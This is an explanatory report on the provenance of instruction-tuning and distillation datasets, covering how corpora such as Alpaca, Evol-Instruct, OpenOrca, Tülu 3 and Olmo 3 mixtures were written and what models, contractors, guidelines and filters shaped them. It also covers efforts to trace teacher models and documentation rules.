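Other developers used ChatGPT to enlarge existing corpora. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for making prompts harder. Its researchers took Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in a randomly chosen way. ChatGPT could add a constraint, deepen the question, make it more specific, require more reasoning steps, add complicated input such as a block of data, or invent a new and rarer prompt in the same field. ChatGPT then answered the new prompt. Four rounds produced 250,000 records.

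For a fair comparison with ChatGPT-based corpora, the researchers also discarded text-davinci-003's answers to the original Alpaca prompts and had ChatGPT write new ones. The prompts in the resulting corpus descend from the 175 seeds, but the answers come from a different model than Alpaca's. A filter dropped evolved prompts whose reply was under 80 words and contained "sorry", because the researchers assumed these prompts were too difficult for the model. The filter would also have removed many short refusals.

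People wrote the rewriting rules for Evol-Instruct. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) gave that job to a model too, asking it to list ways to make a prompt more complex, then to make a plan, carry it out and check the result.

UltraChat's conversations involve no human users. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes how its researchers connected two copies of ChatGPT. One was instructed to imitate a human user, and the other replied. They generated on the order of a million conversations this way.

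OpenOrca returns to human-written questions, which it takes from FLAN, and adds about 1 million responses by GPT-4 and 3.2 million by GPT-3.5. A student model learns from the wording of OpenAI's models, where a crowdworker had once supplied a one-word label. Lian, Goodson and colleagues (2023), a team of six that included one person using the pseudonym "Teknium", released the first model trained on part of this data in *OpenOrca_Preview1*. OpenOrca has about 26 times as many responses as there are messages in OpenAssistant, which had thousands of volunteers.

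| Corpus | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, 2022 | 52,445 instructions | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca, 2023 | 52,000 pairs | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 |
| ShareGPT, as used for Vicuna, 2023 | About 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT |
| Evol-Instruct, 2023 | 250,000 pairs | ChatGPT, from Alpaca's prompts | ChatGPT |
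| UltraChat, 2023 | About a million conversations | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| OpenOrca, 2023 | About 4.2 million pairs | Writers of the datasets in FLAN | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildChat, 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | Users of a free website | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

### Reasoning traces

Since 2025, many new corpora have included reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The best-known teacher is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

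R1 learned its manner of reasoning partly from people. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by trial and error, rewarding correct answers without showing it demonstrations. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style. Another DeepSeek model, V3, then polished the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. The team preferred traces in which the model first made sense of the problem and later checked its work. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. R1 more often writes "I" because of an editorial choice, so the pronoun is not a sign of personality.

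Published accounts differ on how many of these polished traces DeepSeek used. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) refers to thousands, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) to more than 100,000.

After training R1 further, DeepSeek assembled a larger set of about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 are solutions to reasoning problems written by an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 cover writing, role-play and similar tasks, and came from DeepSeek-V3 or its fine-tuning data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek then used the whole set to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

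A mathematical proof leaves little room for opinion, so most of the contestable judgments in this set are probably in the smaller part. To find out who made them, a researcher would have to start again with V3 and the people who trained it.

DeepSeek released the trained models but not the 800,000 samples. But its licence allows anyone to train on R1's output, and other teams have built public corpora by sending R1 their own problems and saving the traces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that training for many reasoning models now begins with traces that developers have taken from existing models, filtered and polished. It also notes that Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models in much the same way as DeepSeek, and that these also became popular teacher models.

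Alpaca, ShareGPT and UltraChat date from an earlier period. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and builders of public corpora now rely mainly on open-weight models, especially those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which they can run themselves. Newer work still reuses parts of the old corpora. *REFINE-AF* (2025), for example, started from the 175 tasks that a few researchers in Seattle wrote in 2022 and used Llama 2 and Mistral models to generate new instructions.

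### One Alpaca answer, traced back to people

An early record in the Alpaca file contains the question "How can we reduce air pollution?" The recommendations in the answer include renewable energy, public transport and vehicle emissions standards. They also include, in the same even tone, a ban on burning fossil fuels, which is a far more disputed policy.

The Stanford researchers chose the teacher and wrote the request that produced this record, but they didn't write the answer. The seed writers had more influence on the question. It's impossible to say how much, because each Alpaca record has fields for the instruction, input and output, but not for the seeds text-davinci-003 saw.

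Text-davinci-003 wrote the whole answer. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained this model on human graders' ratings, using a reward model as it had for InstructGPT. Scale AI, which supplies data and the workers to produce it, says it worked with OpenAI to provide this feedback, but doesn't say how many people took part or who they were.

The closest documented group is the team of about 40 contractors behind InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI. Their demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts from contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. They total roughly 620,000 tokens, compared with about 3.4 million tokens of answers in Alpaca. If the demonstrations behind text-davinci-003 were similar in total length, the model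 wrote several times as much text for Alpaca as people had written to train it.

OpenAI screened the candidates in four ways:

- It asked them to flag sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and compared their choices with the researchers' own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured agreement with the researchers.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
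- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group and used this question to get a broader team.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but used judgment to make the final selection. Two of the four tests therefore favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Contractors from many countries could pass, but they would have found it harder if their sense of what was offensive differed much from the researchers'. The team's nationalities are therefore a weaker guide to the values in its work than those of a random group from the same countries would be.

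Only 19 contractors, fewer than half, answered the voluntary demographic survey. Half of those who gave their gender were men and 44% were women. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree. Respondents included four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points. The survey did not ask about politics or religion.

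Later descriptions make the team sound more Southeast Asian than the survey shows. About 53% of respondents chose "Southeast Asian" as an ethnicity, which would be ten people, but only the four Filipinos gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published results list no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest label. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers set values, reports that 53% of the contractors were based in Southeast Asia.

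The link from these contractors to the Alpaca answer is an inference, because OpenAI has never fully documented who trained text-davinci-003. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reports that Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the model as largely equivalent to InstructGPT, though not identical. Scale AI was involved in both projects. But a similar method doesn't require the same workers, and OpenAI's workforce had changed before. The company surveyed 21 of the people who had rated summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they were more likely to be white and American than the InstructGPT contractors. It is reasonable to think that people recruited and instructed in a similar way to the InstructGPT team shaped text-davinci-003, but it would be a mistake to describe Alpaca as the work of Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors.

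Even a complete staff list would not show who was responsible for the line about fossil fuels. The model could have learned the idea from its pretraining text, and the contractors may never have seen a question about air pollution. They could also have influenced the answer indirectly, by preferring confident lists of recommendations on other subjects.

### When the rules are an author too

OpenAI's researchers shaped InstructGPT through written instructions to contractors, who had to interpret them. Developers of later teacher models also used written rules to train them more directly, which gave the people who wrote the rules more influence over the models' answers.

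Anthropic published an early method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and then revises it. Developers use the revised answers for supervised fine-tuning. Next, a model uses the principles to pick the less harmful answer from each pair, a job that human raters would otherwise do. A person who edits one principle can therefore change thousands of training examples without writing or rating any of them.

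OpenAI took a similar course. For GPT-4, which supplied the responses in about a quarter of both OpenOrca and WildChat, it used a model to grade refusals against a rubric written by people. In May 2024 it published the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including on controversial topics. Later that year it described a technique called deliberative alignment. A model writes training examples with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and the developers remove the rules before training on the examples, so the trained model learns to follow the rules without being shown them.

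A developer who distils such a teacher gets its behaviour without the document that prescribed it. Suppose a company tells its model to stay neutral on abortion, and a university team trains a student model on the replies. The student will probably learn some of that neutrality, even if nobody on the team has read the rule or agrees with it. If the company later changes the rule, the replies in the corpus will still reflect the old one.

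The Chinese state may also have influenced corpora written by Chinese models. Regulations in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". An answer about Taiwan in such a corpus could reflect the developer's own choices, the government's requirements or the developer's guess at what the government would accept.

Public information about the human workers has not kept pace with these documents. *Decoding Alignment* describes the recruitment, screening and demographics of the InstructGPT contractors, but reports finding no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work.

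## How far can the authorship of today's corpora be traced?

Anyone can trace an Alpaca answer to its seed tasks and teacher model, because the Stanford researchers published the tasks and named the model. Few public corpora are documented this clearly. Many combine dozens of earlier datasets, some of which already included others, and their documentation tends to omit the original writers.

### The 2023 audit

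*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular fine-tuning collections, which together held 1,858 datasets. The team, which included lawyers and machine-learning researchers, looked up each dataset's licence, the institutions that created it and the sources of its text. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers by hand to find the text sources, because dataset builders rarely record them in a standard form.

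A licence sets out what others may do with a dataset, and it can be the only clue to who claims the text. About 70% of the 1,858 datasets had no licence listed on the sites where developers download them. Mahari and colleagues reduced that to roughly 30% by checking the original papers and code repositories. They also found that GitHub's licence labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets, and that uploaders often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

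OpenAI's terms of use were the second most common condition, at 12.3% of those recorded. They are a contract, not a licence, and lawyers disagree about whether they bind someone who only downloads text that another person generated. They still help to trace authorship, because they suggest that an OpenAI model wrote some of the text. OpenAI created only 1.3% of the datasets, so looking only at who created each dataset would miss most of those that its models helped to write.

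Academic institutions helped create 69% of the datasets, more than any other group, while industry laboratories helped create 21%. But as Mahari and colleagues point out, such contributors often only download and compile text that other people wrote. Encyclopedias supplied text for about 22% of the datasets and social media for 16%. If a university team selects Reddit threads about divorce and turns them into questions and answers, the record will name the university, even though Reddit users wrote the advice.

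The audit's percentages also give every dataset equal weight, regardless of its size or influence. Five collections, including FLAN, supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. They mostly repackage older research datasets or changes to computer code. One of them, CommitPackFT, counts as 277 datasets, while Alpaca counts as one. The 69% is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the text that most assistants learn from.

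### Reconstructing family trees

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish data lineage, the record of which earlier datasets and models went into a dataset. It starts from 83 datasets, chosen for their downloads, likes and citations, and uses AI agents to search for the direct sources of each one.

One agent reads the dataset's description on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch those documents. Another group identifies the datasets used to build this one, called its parents, and ignores any that appear only as tests or comparisons. For each parent, they record the kind of derivation, the passage that supports the link and a confidence score. A last agent merges different names for the same dataset and removes impossible links, such as a parent newer than its child. People check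 the doubtful cases. The agents then repeat the search for every parent until they reach a dataset with no known source or one from before 2020.

Tracing the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. About 68% of the general-purpose datasets had no traceable parent, compared with 38% of the mathematical ones, whose builders kept reworking the same few collections of problems. One of these collections had 19 direct descendants, while the most reused general-purpose dataset, FLAN, had seven and Alpaca had six.

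Li and colleagues put the average depth of the family tree at 1.05 generations for general datasets and 2.92 for mathematical ones, but the difference is probably smaller. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory, reports average depths of 4.83 for general datasets and 5.18 for mathematical ones in a similar graph of 411 datasets. The two works seem to average over different sets. If Li and colleagues counted datasets without parents as zero, the general datasets with parents in their graph average about 3.3 generations and the mathematical ones 4.7. General corpora can have long histories too. The Tülu 3 mixture, described below, goes back eight generations in the same graph.

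A dataset built from earlier datasets can include the same text twice. Li and colleagues looked for records with an identical instruction, input and output, and found more than 1% redundancy in 17 of the 83 datasets. The highest rate was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, a 2023 compilation. They attribute this to its builder including Self-Instruct both directly and through Alpaca.

That explanation is incomplete at best. Alpaca shares only its seed tasks with Self-Instruct, so including both should produce few identical records. The duplicates may have come in by an undocumented route. As this case shows, a link in the graph reveals little about authorship, because a child dataset can inherit questions, answers or only a method from its parent.

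Another limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agents cannot recover a source that a dataset's builders forgot to report or chose to conceal. The graph also links only datasets, not models, so two corpora with no common ancestor in it could both contain answers from GPT-4. A corpus that a model wrote without seed data would look like an original source.

### Taking a mixture apart

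Some developers publish enough detail for outsiders to trace who wrote the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released its Tülu 3 models with all their training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists every source in the supervised fine-tuning mixture and explains how the team obtained the responses. The team generally kept answers written by people or leading models, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace answers from weaker models and to answer prompts that had none.

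| Part of the Tülu 3 mixture | Examples | Share | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% | Volunteers |
| FLAN | 89,982 | 9.6% | Writers and labellers of older datasets |
| No Robots, OpenAssistant and a few fixed answers | 16,872 | 1.8% | Paid annotators, volunteers and the Tülu team |
| New mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks | 284,919 | 30.3% | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code |
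| Existing mathematics and coding sets | 221,588 | 23.6% | Mainly models |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% | Mainly GPT models |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% | GPT-4 |
| Scientific papers and tables | 15,000 | 1.6% | Mixed or unclear |

People wrote about 22% of the responses, if everything in the first three rows counts as human-written. Nearly all of these come from Aya and FLAN. Outside Aya, people's answers to open-ended requests make up less than 2% of the mixture.

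The human share is probably much smaller when measured by length than by number of examples. FLAN's answers average 128 characters in the audit by Mahari and colleagues, while WildChat's replies average well over a thousand. Since the two sources contribute similar numbers of examples, GPT-4 wrote perhaps ten times as much text as FLAN's contributors. Lambert and colleagues also weighted every token equally in the loss, so GPT-4's longer answers have more influence on training.

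A year later the same laboratory described its next mixtures in *Olmo 3* (2025). The mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct, an ordinary chat model, has 2,152,112 examples and no longer includes No Robots. If the builders left the answers from Aya, FLAN and OpenAssistant unchanged, people wrote about 9% of all the answers in the mixture.

People wrote almost none of the responses in the mixture for Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The builders had DeepSeek's R1 answer the safety prompts and prompts from OpenAssistant, Aya and WildChat, so R1 wrote the part of the mixture where an answer is most likely to involve an opinion or a refusal. In the version for the smaller model, these examples and a small set of tasks about tables make up about 283,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 12%. The rest is mostly mathematics, code and precise instructions, much of it answered by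 Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

The name of a corpus no longer identifies its author. Tülu 3 was trained on answers written by Aya's volunteers, while Olmo 3 Think was trained on R1's answers to the same kind of prompt, in a dataset that still carries Aya's name. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the original release, but from R1 in the version used for Olmo 3 Think. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the builders replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also started its training from the Think model, so Instruct had already been trained on answers from R1 and QwQ-32B before it was trained on its own data mixture.

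Other recent dataset builders also name the models that generated their data. According to *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.1 million examples, includes three sets built with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained from scratch, in which the generated chat replies used for training came mostly from Google's Gemma-4-31B. Without that disclosure, a Tamil speaker using the model would have no reason to suspect Gemma's involvement.

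Djuhera and colleagues complain that even open projects are often vague about how they chose the proportions of their data mixtures. Even when a dataset names its teacher model, that model was itself trained on data that its developer may not have disclosed. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, describe this as a second layer of unknown sources.

### Why authors go missing

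Much of the loss of authorship information happens when builders repackage data. Each new compilation tends to cite the previous one, and after a few rounds nobody knows where the text came from. Builders also have reasons to record little about their sources. Mahari and colleagues mention the effort of attributing hundreds of sources and the growing risk of copyright claims.

Subcontracting also hides who did the work. A developer hires a data company, which may hire workers through an agency or a website in another country, and the dataset's documentation names only the developer or refers only to "human annotators". In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had contracted the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. Their labels were for a safety filter, not an instruction-tuning corpus,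 but contracts for writing and rating answers can be just as hard for outsiders to see.

Terms of use give dataset builders a reason not to disclose a teacher model. OpenAI and other companies forbid customers to train competing models on their output, and a builder who admits to breaking such a rule risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Other terms can encourage disclosure. Since July 2024, Meta has let developers train other models on the output of its Llama models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

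Sometimes even a dataset's builders don't know who wrote its text. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records, which show when someone pastes in text, and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only 44 people, and summarising is an easy task to hand to a chatbot.

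In a larger follow-up on the recruitment site Prolific, the same group estimated the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut the share by about half. The summaries from models were good but resembled one another. When chatbots were forbidden, the summaries contained fewer of the important keywords. A dataset builder who selects for quality may therefore end up favouring workers who break the rule.

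Later measurements outside data labelling give similar figures. In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure is self-reported, so the true share could be higher. These studies don't show how much of any particular corpus was covertly generated by a model. But No Robots and the other human-written sets of 2023 date from the same period, so "human-written" is best read as a description of what the builders asked for.

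A detector can estimate how common the practice is without reliably identifying who did it. Suppose that it flags a share $s$ of the text written by models and a share $b$ of the text written by people. If it flags a share $f$ of a whole dataset, the estimated share by models is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f-b}{s-b}$$

With $s = 0.90$, $b = 0.05$ and $f = 0.30$, the estimated share of model-written answers is 29%, and nearly nine in ten flagged answers came from a model. If models wrote only 2% of the dataset, the same detector would flag about 7% of it, and nearly three-quarters of the answers a builder would lose by deleting everything flagged would be human writing.

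### Looking for an undisclosed teacher

When a developer doesn't name a teacher model, researchers can look for traces of one in the model it trained. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as evidence that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

A model may also call itself ChatGPT because it learned from recent web pages, which include the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted since late 2022. When someone asks it for its name, "ChatGPT" may be the most probable answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) tested 27 models and found this identity confusion in about a quarter of them. It also compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, where a model produces a plausible falsehood, rather than from copying.

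A model that correctly names its developer may still have learned from another developer's models. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues removed responses that contained information about models or their developers. The Olmo 3 team filtered out mentions of other developers and added 290 prompts about the model's own identity. Such filtering helps keep an assistant from giving the wrong name, but it also removes the evidence that an identity test depends on. Tülu 3 could therefore pass such a test even though it learned from hundreds of thousands of answers by OpenAI's models.

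In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee and colleagues (2025) used adversarial questions to see whether models would contradict their official identities. Separately, they compared the models' answers with GPT-4o's for style, structure and content. Most of the well-known models scored high, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Base models scored higher than models with further training, so at least some of the resemblance must come from pretraining text, which can include chatbot output that nobody chose to put there.

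The comparison needs a control. Two models may resemble GPT-4o because they learned from the same web pages, or because GPT-4o writes in an ordinary way. A fairer measure subtracts the resemblance of a control model that started from the same base but never saw the suspected teacher's text:

$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{suspect}, \text{teacher}) - \text{sim}(\text{control}, \text{teacher})$$

Outsiders can seldom calculate this, because they would need the developer's base model and a comparable set of training data from another source.

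In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) trained each student model on text from one of several known teacher models, then tested whether a classifier could match students to their teachers. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Grammatical patterns worked better because the students reproduced the order in which their teachers used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. However, the classifier chose from a fixed list of teachers. If the real teacher isn't on the list, such a test can at best identify a related model.

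### The accusations of 2026

Companies that run models have better evidence, since they can see who is asking the questions. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models, and that users of accounts linked to its employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the three from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies.

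By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek's total is about a sixth of the number of examples in the Tülu 3 mixture, so it could hardly account for a whole model, but it could still affect a model's values. Anthropic said that DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. If so, DeepSeek chose the position that Claude's answers took.

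None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek had responded to earlier allegations. It said that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. Critics of the American companies said that those companies had also trained on other people's writing without permission.

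Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The logs would show only that somebody collected answers, and an investigator would need a particular model's training data to prove that it learned from them. This matters for public corpora because many builders now use Chinese models as teachers. If one of those teachers had learned from Claude, Claude would be an unrecorded indirect source of every corpus that the teacher wrote.

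### What documentation rules ask for

Researchers proposed standards for recording authorship well before ChatGPT. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks dataset builders to describe the language variety, the situation in which people produced the text, and the speakers and annotators, including their demographics. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and maintenance. It asks who collected the data, whether they were students, crowdworkers or contractors, and what they earned.

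Both are voluntary and suit a single dataset better than a mixture of hundreds. Mahari and colleagues therefore designed the Data Provenance Card, a file that software generates from the records of each component. A builder who merges two collections can also merge their cards. The card lists sources, creators and licences, and links to the original documentation for anything else. If nobody recorded who the annotators were, that documentation won't identify them.

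Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content since August 2025. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and the main websites they scraped, and say whether they used conversations with their own users. They must also name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic text for training.

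That last requirement directly addresses undisclosed teachers, although it depends on companies answering truthfully. The template doesn't cover who wrote or rated the human responses, where those people lived or what instructions they received.

The duty also falls on companies that provide models, not on people who compile datasets. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 32 processors in six hours, or 192 processor-hours. Meta reports about 1.46 million processor-hours for training the Llama model they started from. A team that fine-tunes such a model on a public corpus will almost never reach the threshold, and below it the team has no legal duty to say whose answers the model learned.

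## How do guidelines, prompts and filters shape what gets written?

Corpora differ in whether their rules let a volunteer express an opinion, such as that cities should ban cars. The organisers of a corpus usually decide what a good answer is before anyone writes one, and later decide which answers to keep. Their decisions apply to thousands of records at once, so whoever writes a page of instructions can influence a corpus more than the people who write the answers.

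### Four sets of rules

OpenAssistant's organisers gave volunteers detailed rules. The *Guidelines* from LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project, told volunteers to write friendly, concise replies supported by credible sources. Replies about medicine, law or chemistry had to warn of the dangers and say that a language model can be wrong. Kilcher and colleagues based this approach on informed consent, the principle that people should understand a risk before they accept it. They preferred explaining dangers to refusing whole categories of request, but wanted volunteers to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content.

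When a user asked for the assistant's opinion, LAION required volunteers to give at least two common viewpoints and present none of them as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, the volunteer had to explain that the assistant has no personal opinions by default. LAION also forbade volunteers to hide facts to favour one conclusion, or to write anything illegal in Germany, Britain, the United States or their own country.

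People writing prompts were also told not to ask for anything an assistant could only refuse, which presumably left the corpus with fewer refusals than ordinary use would produce. The website's design sometimes conflicted with the written rules. The organisers wanted concise replies but put a progress bar under the reply box to encourage longer ones.

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to consider whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. It put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but for the final evaluations it usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Helpfulness still took priority in these evaluations if an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and on a subject where little was at stake.

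For borderline cases in those evaluations, contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Customer assistants don't usually argue about politics, so this standard probably favoured reticence. The rating form also had a box for answers that expressed a moral judgment.

Dolly's guidelines were much shorter. Databricks gave employees a description of each type of task, with examples, and kept the guidelines "succinct by design" so that more people would finish the tasks. It acknowledged that this might make the records less consistent. For one category, it asked for questions about "opinions and facts about the world at large". The published guidelines have no rules about balance, tone, warnings or refusals.

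The records vary accordingly. One employee answered that the best television series in the world is *Dexter*, because it is so exciting. Another, asked to choose between PlayStation and Xbox, wrote that the choice depends on the player. Databricks also let employees choose their own Wikipedia passages to summarise. One asked for the main arguments for slavery reparations in the United States and what they would cost, but not for the arguments against them.

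For Alpaca, the Stanford team wrote a new prompt that gave explicit requirements to a model, text-davinci-003. The dataset *alpaca inst gen* contains a corrected copy of the prompt. The researchers asked for 20 tasks at a time, with different verbs, varied language and several types of task. They ruled out tasks that a text model could not do, such as making a picture, and required an "appropriate" answer of under 100 words.

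None of these requirements mentions politics, fairness or harm, so text-davinci-003's defaults determined what was appropriate. The word limit also affects the values in the answers, because it leaves little room for a second viewpoint or a caveat. Alpaca's answers average about 65 tokens.

Other builders write values directly into the prompt. The program distilabel, which implements the method of Wang and colleagues, uses principles of harmlessness, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty that its programmers chose, unless the user changes them.

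### One question under each set of rules

The answers below are invented, to illustrate how the rules could affect a reply to "Should our city ban private cars from the centre?"

| Rules | What they require here | An answer that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | At least two viewpoints, neither of them the assistant's | "Supporters expect cleaner air and safer streets. Opponents worry about shops and people with no bus nearby. How good is public transport in your city?" |
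| InstructGPT, for training data | Helpfulness to the user first | "A ban can cut traffic, but people will need other ways to get in. Try it at weekends and count visitors before and after." |
| Dolly | An opinion or facts, from general knowledge | "Yes. I cycle to work, and the cars make the centre miserable." |
| Alpaca | An appropriate answer in under 100 words | "Yes. A ban would reduce pollution and congestion and make the centre safer for pedestrians." |

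A Databricks employee who drives to work could have answered "No" and followed the brief just as well. On OpenAssistant, the cyclist and the driver should both have written something like the first answer.

The difference is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of contributors who favour the ban and $c$ the share who follow a rule against taking sides. If the others write what they think, and following the rule has nothing to do with a person's views, the share of answers that support the ban is

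$$(1-c)\,q$$

Without the rule, $c$ is zero, and switching from a group with 40% support to one with 80% support raises the share of supporting answers from 40% to 80%. If nine in ten contributors follow the rule, the same switch raises it only from 4% to 8%. In this example, introducing the rule changes the corpus far more than replacing the contributors.

The two-viewpoint rule reflects neutrality, a value that somebody chose for the assistant, but it still lets the writer choose the viewpoints. One volunteer might contrast a full ban with a weekend ban, while another might contrast a full ban with no change.

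Kilcher and colleagues report that the models they trained on OpenAssistant followed the guidelines with "a high degree of consistency", but they give no measurement. In a small test of political leanings, one of their models gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT, a result they call very preliminary. The two-viewpoint rule could explain it, but so could the mixture of volunteers or the base model.

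### Examples that writers copy

Instructions often include examples of good work, and writers may imitate them more closely than the organisers intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 English datasets that test how well models understand language. The instructions for crowdworkers contained about eight examples on average. The researchers found the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched the finished dataset for it.

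On average, 73% of the examples shown to workers shared one pattern, as did about 61% of the items the workers wrote. For questions about the duration of events, workers saw only three examples, all beginning with "how long", and 88% of the questions in the resulting test set used that wording. In Quoref, a reading test, variants of "What is the name" made up 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the finished questions.

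Some repetition is natural, because "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions included examples, and in 38% when they didn't. The name pattern in Quoref appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The examples seem to account for much of the repetition, though ten students of language processing are a small and unusual sample.

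Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the datasets and scored them out of 100 on how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Smaller models trained only on items with the common pattern averaged 56 on new items with that pattern and 42 on those without it. Smaller models trained on all the items averaged 56 and 52. Larger T5 models had smaller gaps, but larger BART models trained on all the items had about the same gap as the smaller ones, so a bigger model doesn't reliably solve the problem.

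Part of this finding applies directly to instruction-tuning corpora, because several of the benchmarks, including DROP and PIQA, also went into FLAN. The evidence is indirect for assistant data written from scratch, because Parmar and colleagues measured wording and accuracy rather than stances, and most of the patterns were in questions, which developers usually mask during supervised fine-tuning. But Databricks gave its employees examples, and LAION linked to a document full of them. If those examples had favoured one subject or framing, contributors would probably have copied that too. Nobody has tested how much an opinion in an example changes the opinions that contributors write.

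Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples, or showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. Self-Instruct already varies its examples with each request, but most of them still come from the same 175 seed tasks.

### The case for detailed rules

*Don't Blame the Annotator* warns about badly chosen examples, and *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) names a lack of guidelines as another possible cause of annotation bias. DDS recommends that experts in the field define and validate the instructions, and that organisers check a statistically significant sample of the results.

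Without common rules, the habits of the most active writers can dominate the corpus, as the case of the prolific Aya contributor who misunderstood the task shows. Rules about warnings also protect users from a writer who is careless about medicine, and a rule against taking sides limits the influence of an enthusiast who writes thousands of answers about one cause.

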